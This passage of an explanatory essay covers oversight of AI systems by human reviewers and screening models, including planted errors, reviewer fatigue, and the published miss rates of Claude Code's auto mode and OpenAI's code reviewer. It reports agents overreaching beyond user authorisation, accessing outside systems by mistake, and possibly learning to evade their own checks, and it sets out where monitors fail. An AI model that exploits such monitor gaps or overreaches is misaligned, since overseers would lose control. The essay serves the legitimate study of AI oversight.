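Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. If 5% of decisions contain a planted error and the reviewer gets $10 for each one caught, the reviewer's best level of effort is 5% × 10, or 0.5. The reviewer again catches half the errors, and the average bonus is 25 cents per decision, however accurate the AI is. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones.

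Pay alone may not be enough to get reviewers to catch rare errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that an unequal distribution of rewards improved the detection of rare targets, but rarity affected performance more than reward did.

### Whether overseeing AI makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who use agents must pursue their own goals while judging whether each step is safe, and they get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge. The argument extends Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which is that the more a system can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

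Reviewer fatigue could create a feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success and train on them, the system will produce more such plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

Mitchell and colleagues disagree that people will learn when to trust agents as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that people must follow and authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. They also disagree that better explanations will solve the problem, because people seldom study explanations closely and explanations can themselves increase misplaced trust.

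Their paper is a position paper and does not test the feedback loop. Some of its evidence about lost skills comes from users' own accounts and a study of brain activity during essay writing, so it is unclear how quickly reviewers of AI agents lose the ability to judge them.

In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Anthropic interprets this as closer scrutiny, which would mean that people can still review agents' work attentively when a request warrants it. But a plan also contains more to disagree with. If a plan covered 16 steps and users had a separate 3% chance of objecting to each, they would reject about 39% of plans without reading any step more carefully. Users may also have rejected some plans that had no errors because they preferred another approach.

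### Fewer requests

Asking for approval more often can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second can lead to a worse outcome because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. This result comes from a model of fatigue, not from an experiment on people.

Suppose, using Anthropic's figures, that reviewers catch 17% of dangerous commands in their first 50 prompts of the day and 5% after that. If an operator sends them 500 prompts in random order, they catch about 6% of the dangerous commands. If a sorter picks 50 of those prompts that include 60% of the dangerous commands, reviewers catch about 10% of all the dangerous commands while reading a tenth as many prompts. Both results are poor, so reducing the number of prompts is not enough by itself.

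Mitchell and colleagues suggest that agents finish a logical unit of work and then present all its changes together, so that people can judge related actions in context. The unit has to stay small enough to review properly, and any irreversible action in it still needs approval in advance.

### Planted errors

Airports already use planted errors. Their software projects images of guns, knives or bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags, and screeners learn at once when they spot a planted image. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that many countries require this and that airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many of the images. Some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective.

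*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planting targets helps people find real ones. Students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, adding planted targets with feedback raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant change in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that the students looked first at letters that resembled the target they had seen planted most often, and did not inspect more letters.

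When every planted target was of one type, the students became no better at finding the other type. So if an operator plants only wrong refund amounts, reviewers may keep missing rude replies. Errors that everyone overlooks are the hardest case, because nobody would think to plant them.

Other research is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve cancer detection compared with having two people read each mammogram. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier set of seven experiments in which the only remedy that worked was adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues list several other failed remedies, including forced delays before answering and software that showed people where they had not yet looked.

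Letting people correct hasty answers has had mixed results. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that it greatly reduced misses, but *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that later studies found only a marginal benefit when the task was difficult.

Planting errors measures how much reviewers miss, even if it doesn't improve their work. With 84 planted errors, an operator can estimate a catch rate of about 70% to within ten percentage points, whatever the volume of decisions. If reviewers catch 70% of planted errors and find real errors in 0.7% of decisions, the true error rate is about 1%, assuming real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones and reviewers raise no false alarms. Yin and colleagues suggest planting mistakes the system made in the past, which are more realistic than invented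 ones.

Planting errors can also require little extra work. In a sample of 1,000 decisions with an error rate of 0.1%, adding 52 planted errors raises the share of wrong decisions to about 5% and adds about 5% to the reading. The operator has to leave planted errors out of the error count and make sure they never take effect, even if a reviewer approves them.

### Breaks, rotation and decisions left to people

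Short breaks help with fading attention. In an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection. That schedule takes up about a tenth of a reviewer's time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks and sharing long periods of oversight among several people. Errors remain just as rare under these measures, so a rested reviewer may still miss many of them.

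To reduce deference, reviewers can record their own answer before they see the AI's. This takes longer because they have to solve the problem themselves. An operator could use the method on a small random sample and compare the results with ordinary reviews to find out how much the AI's answer influences reviewers.

Operators can also leave some decisions entirely to people. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. People then work on cases where their judgement is more likely to matter, though the confident cases still need random audits. Wharton similarly recommends systems with predictable strengths and weaknesses, so that staff know where to look.

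Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, to keep the skills they need to judge it. A reviewer who spent one working day in 20 this way would have 5% less time for reviews.

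## AI systems as reviewers, and people checking them

A screening model is an AI system that checks every decision and clears it, blocks it or escalates it to a person. An operator can run as many copies as it can pay for, and they don't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, human testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, while the automated check blocked the same share throughout. Operators with high volumes therefore usually have a model review every decision and have people check the model.

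### How the arrangement works

1. The system proposes a decision. Fixed rules clear the types that can do little harm, such as reading a file.
2. The screening model judges every other decision and clears, blocks or escalates it.
3. People decide the escalated cases and any blocks that users dispute.
4. People also review a random sample of everything that went ahead, whether a rule or the model cleared it.
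5. When people find a mistake, they change the rules or the model's instructions, then test the new version on past mistakes.

People need to check a sample of the decisions the AI reviewer cleared, because checking blocked and escalated cases reveals only false alarms. If they check 3,000 cleared decisions and find no misses, the miss rate is probably below 0.1%, by the rule for rare errors. That still allows up to 1,000 misses per million cleared decisions.

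A clean sample is also weak evidence that the screening model works well. Suppose a system makes 900 dangerous decisions in a million and the model clears all of them. A random sample of 3,000 would still contain none about 7% of the time. The sample gives an upper limit on how many dangerous decisions get through, but that number depends on how often the system errs as well as how often the model catches the errors.

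An operator can measure the model separately by planting dangerous decisions and counting how many the model clears. This costs much less than testing human reviewers, because staff don't have to read the planted cases. With 1,000 planted cases, the operator can measure a 10% miss rate to within about two percentage points. The result applies only to dangers like the planted ones.

### Claude Code's auto mode

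Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code, was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Searches, file reads and edits inside the user's project go ahead unchecked. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks them. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If that stage flags an action, a second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision. The classifier is given the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

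Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose 1,000 out of a million actions overreach. The classifier's first stage alone would block about 85,000 harmless actions and miss 66 overreaching ones. Adding the second stage would reduce the harmless actions blocked to about 4,000 but increase the overreaching ones missed to 170. Even with both stages, about five in six blocked actions would be harmless.

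Few of these false alarms take up anyone's time, because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to proceed. Claude Code asks the user for input after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

### Why miss rates differ between tests

Anthropic has published several miss rates for auto mode:

| Test set | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real overreaching actions | 17% |
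| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out confidential data | 5.7% |
| 1,053 trials with planted dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, before and after improvements | 12%, then 7% |

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a miss rate of 81% in an independent test on deliberately ambiguous cases. They attribute the gap between this and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload, not to an error in Anthropic's figure.

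A miss rate is an average over the cases in a test, so it depends on what share of them are hard. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was unclear. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of dangerous actions when the user's intent is clear and 60% when it isn't. Its miss rate is 10.5% on a test where a tenth of the cases are unclear, and 54.5% on one where nine-tenths are.

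The testers took the 52 real actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes any overreach that nobody noticed. The set is also so small that if the classifier missed nine of the 52, its true miss rate on such actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic also improved the classifier between tests after Apollo Research shared some successful attacks, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Correcting a screening model can therefore help with new cases as well as known ones, though an operator has to check each new version for new mistakes.

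Another company can't learn from any of these figures what auto mode would miss in its own work. To find out, it would have to sample the actions its own agents carried out.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI uses a screening model to review every pull request, or proposed code change, inside the company, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). By October 2025 the model was also reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. It comments on likely faults, and the programmer decides what to do about them. It can read the whole codebase and run code, which helped it find more serious faults and raise fewer false alarms than when it saw only the change.

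The developers found that programmers changed the code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments, and that over 80% of the reactions programmers left were positive. The team also saw fewer cases in which merged code needed repairs.

The first two measures concern the comments it makes, not the faults it misses. OpenAI deliberately accepted that the reviewer would miss some faults in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time. In its formula, a comment is worth making if:

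**chance it is right × cost saved > cost of checking it + chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm**

Suppose a real fault would cost $100, checking a comment costs $20 and a false alarm costs another $30. A comment with an 80% chance of being right has an expected net benefit of $54, but one with a 20% chance has an expected net loss of $24, so the reviewer should leave it out. Code that gets no review comments may therefore still contain faults that the reviewer suspected. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

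Checking the AI reviewer's comments is also difficult. In a talk on the same work, Trębacz (2025) said that even experienced engineers struggled to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Several times, she had dismissed a comment on her own code, then found after an hour's investigation that it was right. If people need an hour to judge each of the model's verdicts, reviewing 3,000 would take one person working full time about a year and a half.

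### Too many verdicts at once

A screening model can save computing by judging many decisions in one call (a single request to the model). Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) tested how this affects accuracy in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*. They used attempts to replicate AI research papers, and experts had already graded these attempts against long lists of criteria. For one attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the work met each of 116 criteria. Agreement with the experts is measured on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

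| How the model judged the 116 criteria | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| All in one call | 0.60 |
| All in one call, with as large a budget as the divided calls had together | 0.60 |
| Divided among several calls | 0.79 |

The last two methods had the same computing budget, both in total and per criterion, and differed only in how many verdicts one call had to return. Extra computing did not help when one call had to answer 116 questions, but splitting the questions across several calls, which the researchers call sharding, did.

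When a code change is split among human reviewers, nobody checks how the pieces fit together. Sharding avoids this problem because it splits the list of criteria across calls and gives each call the whole piece of work. However, the model has to read the work again for every call. Giving each criterion its own call would therefore be wasteful, and it can also be less accurate. Groups of 32 criteria reached an agreement of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for one criterion per call, and needed about one twenty-third as much input.

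Dividing the questions can partly make up for using a weaker model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.75 with divided questions, while the stronger Opus 4.6 scored 0.68 in a single call. With the larger budget, Opus 4.6 matched Sonnet's score.

How much dividing the criteria helps depends on the work. On 13 legal tasks, it raised Opus 4.8's agreement with lawyers only from 0.63 to 0.66 at equal budget. On 22 questions about the reliability of clinical trials, it helped the weakest model but not the stronger ones, which could already handle that many. It also didn't help with 64 separate code fixes that the model could check by reading each one. An operator can find the right group size by testing progressively larger groups on decisions that people have already judged. This takes some human time at the start but none for each later decision.

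### When the reviewer shares the system's errors

Better instructions and smaller groups do not help if the screening model has the same misconception as the system it checks. OpenAI's code reviewer and its code-writing agent use the same model for different tasks. In a test on known faults, the reviewer found a larger share of the faults in human-written code than in the agent's code. Programmers acted on 53% of its comments on human-written changes, compared with 46% on changes written entirely by the agent.

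Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code, which may differ in other ways. They still monitor whether the model learns to get around its own checks, but admit they have no clean way to measure this.

MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues. They trained one language model to be fixated on Italian food and another on military submarines. They built an activation oracle, a tool that answers questions about what is going on inside a model, from each one. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation of the model it was built from but caught the other model's. The same pattern appeared in 20 models trained to keep a secret word. The experiments used artificial quirks and a special kind of auditing tool, so the effect may be weaker for ordinary mistakes.

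If a system gets 1% of decisions wrong and a screening model misses 20% of errors of every kind, 0.2% of decisions are still wrong after screening. But if half the errors come from a misconception that the two models share, and the screening model misses 90% of those and 20% of the rest, 0.55% of decisions are still wrong. A test that planted only errors unrelated to the misconception would still suggest a miss rate of 20%.

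An operator can screen decisions with a different company's model, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. People are more likely than another model to notice a misconception that AI systems share, which is another reason to have them check a sample of the decisions the screening model cleared. They should judge each decision before they learn that the model cleared it, so that they are less likely to defer to it.

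### Open-ended work

Screening is easier when there is a clear standard, such as whether the user authorised a command, but research proposals have no such standard. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

The researchers first scored proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers were strongly confident in, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most models did about as well as guessing.

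With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5's score was barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked better, so agreement with researchers doesn't show that a judgment was right. A reader of *TASTE* also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion.

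Models do much better when an experiment can settle the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems with measurable results. Claude Opus 5.5 chose its experiments well enough to match the score of the best expert attempt with less than half the compute. *rTaste* (2026), by contrast, had research agents choose among their own proposed experiments before seeing any results, and found no evidence that their choices were better than taking the first experiment they had written down.

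An AI system can be good at research but poor at judging which research to do. If operators use screening models to make such judgements, people will have to check a larger share of the judgements, and each check may take hours.

### What outsiders can verify

A screening model can also miss problems in decisions it never receives. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had gained access to real outside systems by mistake, and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth case, which Anthropic discovered only after noticing the gap while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

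Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%). Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. Even at two minutes per transcript, one person working full-time would have needed about 150 years to read them. People could not have done this search without AI, but the earlier gap shows why a random sample should come from a complete record of what the system did, not just from what the screening model was given.

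Published evidence may also make a company's monitoring look better than it is. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave METR's view of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

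METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact it but made no redactions. An operator that buys a screening model usually has even less information than METR had, so it can't safely replace its own random samples with the seller's figures.

### Whether human work stays bounded

With a screening model, people spend less time on individual decisions and more on rules, disputed cases and samples. These grow in different ways:

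| Human work | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
| Writing and revising rules | New kinds of work, tools and customers |
| Testing the screening model | New kinds of danger and new versions of either model |
| Sampling cleared decisions | New kinds of work and new versions, or volume if the operator can accept only a fixed total of errors |
| Deciding escalated and disputed cases | Volume, unless the share of such cases falls |

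The work of writing rules depends mostly on how varied the agents' actions are. Auto mode has more than 20 default rules about what to block, and by default it trusts only the code repository where the agent is working. A company can add its own servers and services to the trusted list once, whether its agents take a thousand actions a day or a million. But variety tends to increase with volume. A situation that arises once in a million actions comes up once a day at a million daily actions and 100 times a day at a hundred million. At that higher volume, still rarer situations also start to appear.

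Disputed cases are the main obstacle to limiting human work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that screens actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions from use inside the company, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do little damage. The screening model reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. After these refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

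Without the screening model, all 720 would have needed a person's approval. The table assumes five minutes for each request and eight-hour shifts.

| Actions a day | People needed to approve 720 in 10,000 | People needed to answer 3 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 750 | 3 |
| 10 million | 7,500 | 31 |
| 100 million | 75,000 | 313 |

The screening model reduces the work by a factor of 240, but the remaining work still grows in proportion to volume. The model also misses some dangerous actions, including about 10% of overreaching actions in a synthetic test. Trębacz and colleagues say it should not be treated as a guarantee of security or as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

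Suppose the operator in the table also spends 16 staff hours a day on rules and samples, whatever the volume. Its staff then work 41 hours a day at a million actions, or about 0.15 seconds per action, and 2,516 hours at a hundred million, or 0.09 seconds per action. Further growth would barely lower the time per action, because almost all staff time at that volume goes to requests from the agent. The computing cost of screening also grows with volume, although it may be small compared with the cost of staff.

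To keep the cost of review per action falling, people have to settle whole classes of disputes at once. If agents keep asking whether they may install a certain software package, one new rule can answer all of them. But no general rule can establish whether a particular user who said "clean up old branches" meant the shared copies too. The number of such questions will keep growing with volume, but the users can answer them. Each user's share stays the same if the number of users grows as fast as the number of actions, but grows tenfold if each user runs ten times as many agents.
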